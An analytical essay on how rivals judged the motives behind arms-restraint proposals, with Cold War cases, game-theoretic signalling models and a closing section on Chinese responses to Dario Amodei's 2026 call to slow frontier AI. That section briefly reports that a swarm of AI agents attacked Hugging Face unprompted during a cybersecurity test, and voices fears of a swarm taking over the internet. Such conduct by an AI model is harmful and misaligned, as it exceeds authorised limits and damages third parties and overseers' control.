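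Mobile missiles offer a sharper test of motives, because Schelling and Halperin's theory favours weapons that an enemy cannot find. American officials said they objected to mobile missiles because inspectors could not count them reliably. In internal papers, officials conceded that the missiles were potentially much more survivable than fixed ones, but complained that the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them. For an official who wanted stability, the difficulty of targeting them would have been a reason to allow them. But the American government was divided. It planned mobile missiles of its own, and by November 1987 the Pentagon was the only agency that still opposed allowing them.

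Gorbachev knew the bargain was uneven. In 1990 he complained to James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds." Soviet analysts calculated that under a nominal limit of 6,000 warheads each, the counting rules would let the United States deploy about 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Gorbachev signed anyway, believing that the Soviet Union was safe as long as it could retaliate. He told colleagues that they could forget about building socialism if they counted every rifle. By 1991 he also badly needed Western money. Soviet suspicions of American motives were largely correct, but Gorbachev did not consider them reason enough to refuse.

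### Soviet proposals and Western opinion

Evidence about Soviet motives is thinner, and much of it comes from memoirs. *The Purposes of Arms Control* calls it limited and mixed, but finds some reason to believe that Soviet leaders also kept seeking a margin of nuclear superiority.

The Soviet Union's opening offer at START in 1982 would have frozen the build-up of strategic weapons, banned long-range cruise missiles and limited each side to between four and six of its newest missile submarines. These terms would have blocked new American weapons while protecting the Soviet land-based force from deep cuts. Soviet memoirists say the aim was to make sure their forces could survive an attack. The offer could have come from a government worried about survival or from one seeking an advantage.

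In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences in space. Moscow answered with a propaganda campaign. Within days the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov said in the party newspaper *Pravda* that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first without suffering retaliation. In April the paper published an open letter in which Soviet scientists made a similar case.

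The campaign was meant to turn opinion against an American weapon, but the fear behind it was older than SDI. Soviet research institutes had worried since the late 1960s that American MIRVs could destroy Soviet missiles in the ground. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, only about 300 Soviet land-based missiles would have survived an American first strike in 1979, while American estimates ran as high as 650. Even a modest defence might have stopped many of the surviving missiles. A ban would also have suited Moscow because the Soviet Union had judged its own national missile defence project infeasible and abandoned it in 1967.

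In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, in three stages, with a ban on space weapons. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) draws on the recollections of Soviet officials, who say the plan's drafters, led by Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. They expected a refusal to give Moscow a strong negotiating position and a propaganda victory. If Washington did accept, Akhromeyev reasoned, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons.

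Gorbachev had a different purpose. He thought Reagan might accept the proposal, because Reagan had often said he wanted a world without nuclear weapons. According to Andrei Grachev, his spokesman and biographer, Gorbachev also "trapped" his generals into supporting deep cuts by adopting a plan they had written. Grachev was close to Gorbachev and may have been generous to him, but Gorbachev's large concessions over the next few years support this account.

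American officials disagreed about the plan too. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, called it largely propaganda that used Reagan's hopes as "bait to stop SDI." Reagan asked why they should wait until 2000. Shultz wanted to engage with the plan and thought abolition might benefit the United States, because only nuclear weapons and missiles made the Soviet Union a superpower. Akhromeyev and Shultz each thought abolition could leave his own side stronger. Adelman was right about what the drafters expected but probably wrong about Gorbachev.

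Gorbachev wanted to influence the Western public, and he told colleagues that the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 was part of a "peace offensive." But his appeal to Western opinion is not evidence for Reagan's 1982 charge that Soviet agents had instigated the American freeze movement.

### How far the records can settle the question

People also tailor what they say in private meetings to their audience. In his diary for 3 February 1986, Reagan wrote that he had refused to dismiss Gorbachev's plan as a publicity stunt. The minutes of that day's meeting show him taking a harder line, and the National Security Archive suggests he may have done so for the benefit of the officials who opposed a positive reply. Gorbachev may similarly have talked about a peace offensive partly to win over sceptical colleagues.

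A single memorandum about gaining an edge proves little about a whole government's motives. Suppose ten officials work on a proposal, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of writing such a memorandum. The chance that at least one of them will write one is about 89 per cent. The terms a government demands are better evidence of its motives, especially when it could have reached an agreement without them.

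In every case here, at least some of the officials behind the proposal wanted an advantage. The same may not be true of most restraint proposals, because historians tend to study famous and bitterly disputed ones. If 30 of 100 proposals aimed at advantage, and historians examined 80 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of the rest, they would study 24 proposals that sought advantage and 14 that did not. Proposals that sought advantage would then make up 63 per cent of the cases studied, about twice their true share.

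Missing records can also make proposers seem more sincere than they were. A government that hides its violations, as Moscow did with its biological weapons programme, can look sincere for years. Historians also cannot count the offers that a government never made because it would have had to give up a lead.

Some advocates of competitive arms control now publish their advice. In 2021 *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, from the Washington research group NPEC, presented a study by John D. Maurer. The study's first rule is that the United States should avoid limiting military technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. An American offer to limit such a technology would break that rule, but a rival that was catching up could still suspect that the offer was meant to preserve the lead.

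## Terms and first steps that made restraint acceptable

A proposer can answer a rival's suspicion by changing what the rival believes about its intentions, or by changing the terms so that the rival has less to lose. The official in the earlier example valued a joint halt at 10 points if the proposer was sincere and −20 if it was an opportunist. If the official puts the chance of sincerity at one in three, the country loses 10 points on average by joining. If the proposer did something that raised that chance above two in three, the country would gain on average. Or the proposer could leave the official just as suspicious and offer something worth more than 10 points that the country would keep whether or not the proposer was sincere.

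Changing beliefs takes a costly signal, but compensation can be cheap to give, as long as the rival values it.

### Osgood's plan of announced steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for getting two hostile powers out of an arms race without waiting for a treaty. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Under his rules, reprinted in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a government would publicly announce each friendly step before taking it, describe it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other side to respond in some form. It would spread the steps across science, trade, law and arms so the rival could not predict the next one. It would continue for a considerable time even without a response, but take larger risks only as the rival reciprocated.

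The government that adopts the plan acts first. This avoids the argument over who must do so, which had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The two sides also do not need to agree on what counts as an equal sacrifice.

Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a state may match every small step and still cheat when the stakes are higher and cheating is more tempting. Osgood seems to have recognized this risk. Bidgood notes that by 1980 Osgood had expanded his list of conditions to ten and put much more emphasis on protecting the state that goes first.

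### How large the first step must be

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Andrew Kydd (2000) modeled reassurance between states and found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. A concession has to be large enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but small enough that a trustworthy one would.

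*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a version with simple payoffs. Two players meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate.

| Outcome for the player | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Each player knows its own type and believes with probability t that the other is benign. The first-round payoffs are multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in the first step compared with what follows.

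A hostile player can cooperate in the first round to look benign. Doing so costs it α whoever the other player is, because it either passes up a chance to exploit a benign player or lets another hostile player exploit it. The disguise pays only if the other player is benign, in which case the hostile player gains 2 by exploiting it in the second round. So the disguise is not worth its cost when:

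α > 2t

A benign player also takes a risk by cooperating first. Compared with holding back, it gains α if the other player is benign and loses α if the other is hostile. It also earns 2 in the second round if the other player is benign. It will therefore cooperate when:

α × (1 − 2t) < 2t

Only benign players will take a first step that meets both conditions, so the step is convincing.

| Initial trust (t) | Smallest step that a hostile player would refuse | Largest step that a benign player would risk |
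|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd concludes that some workable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other, but the table shows that it can be hard to find. At a trust level of 0.33, the largest acceptable step is three times the smallest convincing one. At 0.05, it is only about a ninth larger, and no government can measure a rival's trust that precisely. A slightly smaller step would not convince the rival, and a slightly larger one would be too risky for a sincere proposer.

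This also shows a weakness in Osgood's advice to begin with small gestures. A state that wanted to exploit its rival would make a series of them if they led the rival to make a large concession later.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Medium-sized first steps led to the most cooperation, as Kydd had predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players accounted for less than 60 per cent of the cooperative opening moves. When it was worth twice as much, they accounted for nearly 85 per cent. But when initial trust was one in three, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even after medium-sized first steps. Governments have more time to think than these students did, but they know less about what their rivals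 want.

Kydd applied his theory to Gorbachev, whose test halt had not persuaded Reagan to stop testing. On Kydd's account, American leaders changed their minds when Gorbachev pulled out of Afghanistan and eastern Europe, which a Soviet leader bent on expansion would not have done.

### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

The best-known case of Osgood's method began on 10 June 1963, when Kennedy (1963) announced in his *American University Commencement* speech that talks on a complete test ban would soon open in Moscow. He also pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he presented this pledge as a way "to make clear our good faith."

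The Clinton St. Quarterly reports that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded five days later by ordering a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days the two governments had agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline." Russia Matters reports that after the test ban treaty that summer, both announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, along with modest troop withdrawals in central Europe.

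The pledge was a weak signal by Kydd's standard, because Kennedy gave up very little by making it. A memorandum by an aide to General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, partly explains why. American officials expected the Soviets to begin another series of atmospheric tests soon, while the United States would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*. Kennedy therefore gave up no atmospheric tests that he could have held in the following year, and the pledge might have shamed Moscow into cancelling some of its own. Khrushchev may not have known this, in which case the pledge looked more generous to him than it was.

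He also seems to have cared about the rest of the speech, in which Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. In July he told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that the speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. Friendly words are usually too easy to say to prove anything, but Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, model how they can reassure. A hostile state that keeps up a friendly public story has to hide its hostile policies, and hiding them is a burden.

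Kennedy does not appear to have been following Osgood. Bidgood found that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book, which someone in Michigan had sent in. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

The exchange of gestures had slowed by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose study the Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching election year. He also thought that Washington had not expected the Soviets to offer initiatives of their own. Washington then had to match them or spoil the new mood, and it risked losing control of the process.

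### The bargain that left out underground tests

Friendlier relations did not settle the dispute over inspections for underground tests, which had blocked a complete test ban since 1958. According to National Security Archive (2003), Washington started at about 20 inspections a year and came down to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy would have considered 6 or even 5. Moscow usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again at the end of 1962.

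A misunderstanding made the remaining gap harder to close. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets thought he had offered two to four inspections, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Khrushchev thought he had made a concession by accepting American terms, but was then told that the terms were different.

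Khrushchev's deeper objection was to inspection itself. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." On 15 July 1963 he told Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, that he would permit no inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks records their reply that their governments would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water without inspection. The three countries initialled the treaty ten days later.

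The bargain worked because each side could detect the banned explosions from outside the other's territory. An atmospheric test scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the parties had a high chance of catching a cheat, and neither had to reveal anything. Washington also gave up an exception for peaceful explosions, and in return Moscow accepted a right to withdraw.

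The treaty was also easier for Moscow to accept because the Soviet Union had caught up in some respects. In late 1961 its negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, defended the return to testing by saying that the United States was ahead and that Moscow could not let it keep that advantage. Both countries then tested heavily until the end of 1962.

Some American officials used the prospect of the Soviets catching up as a selling point. Taylor's aide recorded that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had told the Soviet ambassador that the United States was ahead in battlefield nuclear weapons and that the Soviets could catch up under an atmospheric ban. They may also have suggested that Washington would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviets overdid theirs, but the aide's two records differ on whether Thompson had already said this or only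 could say it.

If Thompson made that offer, his government soon undercut it. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that underground testing continued, and in August the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing larger underground tests. The aide thought the Soviets must see this as a "low blow." Kennedy needed the Chiefs' support to get the treaty through the Senate, but the terms that reassured Americans made it less attractive to Moscow.

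The two superpowers accepted the treaty only after dropping the ban on underground tests, which would have limited their weapons programmes most. Underground testing became routine, and China rejected the treaty partly because the exemption let the leading nuclear powers keep testing.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, a step few governments have ever taken with a whole class of weapons. He added toxins in February 1970. As Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* recounts, the United States destroyed its entire stockpile over the next three years, though it continued research on defences.

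Moscow seemed to respond. It had opposed a British draft treaty banning the weapons, but changed its position in 1971 and worked out a final text with Washington. The two governments removed the British provisions for on-site verification, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and built a much larger secret programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build it to between 1969 and 1971, just as the Americans were giving up biological weapons. Soviet scientists were to use new genetic engineering techniques to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that it eventually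 had more than forty sites. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the treaty.

Alibek recalls that Soviet specialists did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans had hidden their work better. He joined the programme several years after the speech, so he is a better witness to what his colleagues believed than to why the Politburo acted. The American government may have encouraged the disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former US diplomat, later reported that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false information that a secret programme was continuing.

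Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons also gave up less than it seemed to. The United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon had described biological weapons as unpredictable, so even an American government with hostile aims might have given them up. Soviet officials also could not easily confirm that the United States had done so, since a laboratory that develops vaccines looks much like one that develops weapons.

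Better proof that the Americans were telling the truth might not have helped, because Moscow had a reason to build either way. If they were lying, the Soviet Union needed a programme to match theirs. If they were honest, a secret programme would give it a weapon that its main rival lacked. Kydd's model describes how well-meaning states can identify each other, but a clear signal cannot stop a state from wanting to exploit its rival.

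Zilinskas points to another motive, which had little to do with Nixon. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists could get money for genetic engineering by promising weapons. The decision papers remain secret, so nobody can say how much weight the Politburo gave each reason.

### Hughes's offer and the naval ratio

The Washington Conference of 1921 to 1922 shows how terms can satisfy a weaker power that remains suspicious. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened it on 12 November 1921 by unexpectedly offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, totalling about 846,000 tons. The United States had already spent more than $300 million on the 15 that were under construction. Hughes then named the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to scrap, totalling about 583,000 and 449,000 tons respectively.

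Hughes proposed a ten-year halt to new construction and a 5:5:3 ratio of warships for the United States, Britain and Japan. His offer was both a sacrifice and a demand, because the United States would scrap more warships than either of the others but end up level with Britain and well ahead of Japan.

Japan's naval experts wanted 70 per cent of American strength instead of 60 because they reasoned that an attacker needed about 1.5 times the defender's strength to win. At 10 to 7, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, and at 10 to 6, 1.67 times. The difference came to only 52,500 tons under the final treaty, about one and a half of the largest battleships it allowed, but it would put the American fleet above the strength that the experts thought an attacker needed.

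Article XIX of the treaty compensated Japan by barring the United States, Britain and Japan itself from building new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. An American fleet sent against Japan would therefore have no well-defended base nearby to refuel and repair its battleships. If the fleet lost a fifth of its strength on the way, the American advantage would fall from 10 to 6 to 8 to 6, or 1.33, and Japan would be safe by its own experts' rule.

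This was a good trade because Japan gained far more from the clause than the United States gave up. Leading senators had told Hughes that Congress would not pay to fortify Guam and the Philippines anyway.

Hughes was also helped by American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley, who were reading the Japanese delegation's cables. On 28 November Tokyo told its delegates to try for 65 per cent if they could not get 70, and to accept 60 as a last resort if the powers agreed to leave Pacific defences as they were. Hughes held to 60, and in December the Japanese accepted it with the limit on fortifications. They also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship he had wanted scrapped.

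The cables helped Hughes find the lowest ratio Japan would accept, but they also show that the compensation mattered. Tokyo had privately tied 60 per cent to the status quo on fortifications before the Americans agreed to it.

The three governments also had a financial reason to end the naval race, even without clever terms, because none could comfortably afford it. The navy was taking close to a third of Japan's national budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, believed that Japan could not outbuild the United States, so he saw the ratio as a limit on a rival with far more steel and shipyards. The US Congress was reluctant to finish the ships that Hughes offered to scrap, so he was giving up less than one would think from their tonnage.

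Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, never accepted the ratio, which he thought branded Japan as inferior. Yardley's book about the codebreaking, published in June 1931, sold well in Japan and gave such critics new material. That September the army began its conquest of Manchuria, and over the next few years officers who opposed naval limits gained control of the navy. The US Navy had stayed below the treaty limits for years, but in March 1934 Congress authorized building up to them, so Japan could expect its real position to worsen.

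In the autumn of 1934 Japan asked for an equal ceiling for all the major navies. Britain and the United States refused, and on 29 December Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. The fortification clause, which had compensated Japan for a smaller navy, was still in force, but it was not enough for a government that now wanted freedom to expand in Asia and saw the ratio itself as an insult.

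### Unequal cuts in the INF Treaty

The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The cuts were unequal because both sides had to reach zero and the Soviet Union started with more. It gave up even more warheads than missiles, because the SS-20, its most modern missile of this type, carried three.

However, each American missile mattered more to Moscow than one of its own. Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes, while Soviet missiles in Europe could not reach the United States. A Soviet general could therefore accept giving up two missiles to remove one American missile.

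The terms alone cannot explain the treaty, because Reagan had offered the core of it in November 1981 and Moscow had refused. Between then and 1987, the United States deployed the missiles it had offered to forgo in Europe, and Gorbachev came to power.

Judging by the dates, Gorbachev's arrival probably mattered more. When the first American missiles reached West Germany in November 1983, the Soviet government under Yuri Andropov walked out of the talks. The missiles stayed, and neither Andropov nor his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, took the offer. Gorbachev at first insisted that Reagan limit his space defence programme, but he dropped that condition in February 1987 and later took the offer. He also accepted inspectors at missile bases and outside a missile factory, which earlier Soviet leaders had refused. Still, there might have been no deal to make if the Americans had never deployed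 their missiles. Von Hippel gives part of the credit to European and American protesters, who pushed Reagan to take arms reduction seriously.

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush later used something close to Osgood's method. In September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would withdraw almost all of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment. Von Hippel counts more than 3,000 artillery shells, missiles and bombs removed from NATO countries. Gorbachev replied within days by promising to remove nuclear weapons from Soviet ground forces. They signed no treaty and agreed on no ratio or inspections. But Bush's main worry was that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads, so he had reason to move first even if he doubted Soviet promises.

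### Agreeing before anyone has much to lose

A third way to change who gains is to act before either side knows who will lead. Suppose the winner of a future race would gain 20 points, the loser would lose 20, and a ban would save each side 5 points of expense and danger. A state that thinks it has an even chance of winning expects no net gain from the race and should prefer the ban. At a 60 per cent chance, it expects to gain 4 points, which is less than the 5 the ban would save, so the ban is still slightly better. At 65 per cent, it expects to gain 6 and will refuse. A ban is therefore possible only while both states put their chances below about 63 per cent. Two evenly matched governments can fail to agree on one because both are too optimistic about winning.

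Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent. Seven of the signatories claimed parts of Antarctica, and the United States and the Soviet Union reserved the right to make claims of their own. The treaty neither recognizes nor cancels these claims. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim, so a state that was slow to build stations would not be at a legal disadvantage.

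The treaty also lets each party's observers enter any station at any time. Moscow agreed to this while refusing in the test ban talks to let inspectors travel freely within the Soviet Union. The difference fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, because a visitor to an Antarctic research station could learn nothing that would help bomb Soviet airfields.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was harder, since both superpowers already had large rockets. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy US defence secretary, said the United States did not intend to extend the arms race into space. In July 1963 Kennedy told Harriman to ask in Moscow about an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. According to the Office of the Historian's summary, the two sides had outlined such an agreement by the end of that year. The treaty bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and military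 bases from the Moon.

But the treaty let the parties keep what they already valued. It does not cover ballistic missiles, which pass through space on the way to their targets, or spy satellites. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a weapon designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. Washington chose to treat the tests as consistent with the treaty.

These treaties may have succeeded because what they banned had little military value. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to aim and maintain than a missile in a silo. Nobody had a pressing military use for Antarctica. An early ban can collapse if the weapon later becomes useful. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 aircraft looked more promising, and Germany and France were among the powers that declined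 to renew the ban.

Proposing restraint early does not help a latecomer if one state is already far ahead. The Baruch Plan came less than a year after the first use of the atomic bomb, but the United States had a monopoly on the weapon, and both Washington and Moscow knew that the Americans were ahead.

### The cases compared

| Feature | Case | Result | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced first step | Kennedy's pledge, 1963 | Soviet gestures in return; the exchange slowed within months | Both leaders wanted calmer relations after the Cuban missile crisis |
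| Leaving out the disputed activity | Test ban, 1963 | Treaty in ten days; underground tests continued | Khrushchev wanted to isolate China |
| One-sided renunciation | US biological weapons, 1969 | Treaty in 1972; secret Soviet programme | Moscow may have wanted the weapons whatever Washington did |
| Compensation in another field | Pacific fortifications, 1922 | Japan accepted 60 per cent until it gave notice in 1934 | None of the three wanted to pay for a race |
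| Unequal cuts to an equal limit | INF Treaty, 1987 | Both sides destroyed all their missiles of this type | Gorbachev's new policy and the American deployment |
| Matching steps without a treaty | Short-range weapons, 1991 | Large withdrawals on both sides | The Soviet Union was collapsing |
| Early timing | Antarctica, 1959; space, 1967 | Both bans still in force | The forbidden weapons had little value |

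### How much political change explains

The Soviet Union had earlier rejected two of these agreements on nearly the same terms, and its situation changed more than the offers did before it accepted them. The United States proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the seas in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963. The missile agreement proposed in 1981 took six years to reach.

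Harriman attributed the change in 1963 to Khrushchev's battle with the Chinese communists, which he described as Khrushchev's first concern in a cable from Moscow on 18 July. He expected Khrushchev to get as many countries as possible to sign the test ban, leaving China alone in refusing. If Harriman was right, Khrushchev accepted the ban for a reason that no American concession had created. The Soviet Union had also finished a large test series and wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany.

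The terms still mattered. At a meeting on 15 July, Khrushchev refused a complete ban with inspections but agreed to pursue a partial one without them. His quarrel with China and his opinion of Kennedy were the same for both offers, so the difference in terms must explain his different answers. Tokyo's answer also depended on the terms, since its instructions of November 1921 authorized its delegates to accept 60 per cent only with a limit on fortifications.

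Good terms also failed where the rival wanted something else. Churchill offered to drop two British battleships for each German one, but German leaders still blocked a deal. The NPT offered peaceful nuclear technology and a right to leave, but India stayed out because neither would protect it from China. Gorbachev extended his halt to nuclear testing four times and let American seismologists monitor it, but Reagan's officials wanted to go on testing for their own reasons.

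Most of these cases are famous because they produced a treaty, so they can't establish how often a given feature succeeds. They do suggest that political change decides whether a rival is ready to accept restraint, and that the terms decide which kind. A proposal that fails can therefore be useful later. When Khrushchev ruled out inspection in July 1963, Harriman and Hailsham already had a text for a partial ban, which their governments had written the previous August. The Soviets objected to only two of its provisions, and the negotiators settled those within days.

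## How China and the United States read calls to slow frontier AI

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. The signatories said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to coordinate a slowdown. A country that was behind in AI could find little to object to in their statement, because it set no limits and did not mention protecting a lead.

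Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development in an essay of 12 September. In January he had thought this impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026). Two developments changed his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

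The reversal suggests his fear of AI is sincere, since he had to abandon a position he had taken in public. His view of China changed much less. In both January and September, he expected Chinese developers to keep going if the democracies alone slowed down.

### What the essay asked of China

Amodei's plan would first place outside evaluators in each company. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The governments of those countries would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

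Dario Amodei sets a limit on how far democracies should slow down before China agrees to anything. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead and, Amodei thinks, take the risks those companies were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he writes, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

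Amodei therefore wants to extend America's lead. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides restricting chip sales, he wants Washington to withhold chipmaking machines and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use data centres in other countries. He also wants to protect American models from theft and to stop unauthorized distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

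Amodei insists that any agreement with China include strict verification, because China would gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States held back in the belief that China would do the same, and China did not. According to *Whether or Not AI Brakes, China Gets Dragged In* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, he also wants global pacing to protect the lead of the United States and its allies, at least in the near term.

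These requests are consistent if the lead is treated as time American companies can use for caution. Amodei hopes that slowing down could give safety researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the American lead averages seven months. If that is right, American companies could delay a dangerous model by at most seven months and still build it first. A delay of one or two years would require either a longer lead or Chinese agreement.

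The table shows how a seven-month lead would change over two years under different policies. It gives the lead in months of progress at today's speed, and the speeds are invented for illustration.

| Policy | US speed | Chinese speed | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | 100% | 100% | US ahead by 7 months |
| US slows alone | 80% | 100% | US ahead by 2.2 months |
| US slows sharply alone | 50% | 100% | China ahead by 5 months |
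| Both slow equally | 80% | 80% | US ahead by 7 months |
| US slows and tighter controls slow China more | 80% | 60% | US ahead by 11.8 months |

The last row is close to what Amodei proposes for the years before an agreement. That approach would let American companies be careful without falling behind, but only by slowing China without its consent. It would be worse for China than a freeze, which would at least stop the gap from growing.

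China also loses from equal pacing if it is catching up. If it would otherwise advance at 110 per cent of the American speed, the American lead would fall from 7 months to 4.6 in two years, but equal pacing would keep it at 7.

A Chinese official has to guess less about Amodei's aims than Soviet officials did about Nixon's, because Amodei published his wish to widen the lead, while Kissinger put his hope for "a U.S. edge" in a secret memorandum. But Amodei runs a company that can only ask for export controls, whereas Kissinger was writing for a president.

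Amodei compares talks with China to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, according to a Radio France Internationale report on the Chinese-language site Aboluowang (2026). The comparison supports his view that rivals can negotiate limits while they compete. It may not reassure a Chinese official who knows the history, because Nixon's government used those talks to steer the competition towards technologies where America led.

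### How Chinese voices answered

The Chinese foreign ministry gave the mildest reply. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticized fearmongering and "vicious competition" and called for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", as quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would consider slowing down, which left room for AI talks at the summit ten days later.

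The commerce ministry was harsher, although it may not have been responding to the essay. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". But the Associated Press story carried by ABC News links the ministry's complaint about an American "monopoly" to a different dispute. A few days before the essay appeared, the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

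State media made the accusation of lock-in most directly. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" "packed with containment provisions". A separate news report in the paper quoted Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, who thought Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down.

The two aims are compatible in principle, since a state can strengthen its position before it negotiates. Anthropic had argued in May that a large American lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. But a stronger position helps the leader get an agreement only if the laggard can gain something by signing. Amodei would keep the chip controls whether or not China agreed to pacing, so China could not get them lifted by cooperating.

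Chinese researchers put more weight on commercial motives. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that once people believe an AI company's technology will decide the fate of nations, the company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and gains political influence and a higher valuation. The motive is plausible, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. However, the Global Times is a state newspaper and chose which experts to quote, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese academics think in general.

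Some Chinese commentators accepted part of Amodei's case. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, believes that Amodei wants to reduce the risks of AI. But Hu (2026) argues in *Amodei Wants to Make the Frontier AI Slowdown a Cage for China's AI* that Amodei also wants to hold back a competitor and needs Washington to do it for him. As evidence, Hu cites the controls listed in Amodei's essay, which he says show that this second aim is strong and undisguised.

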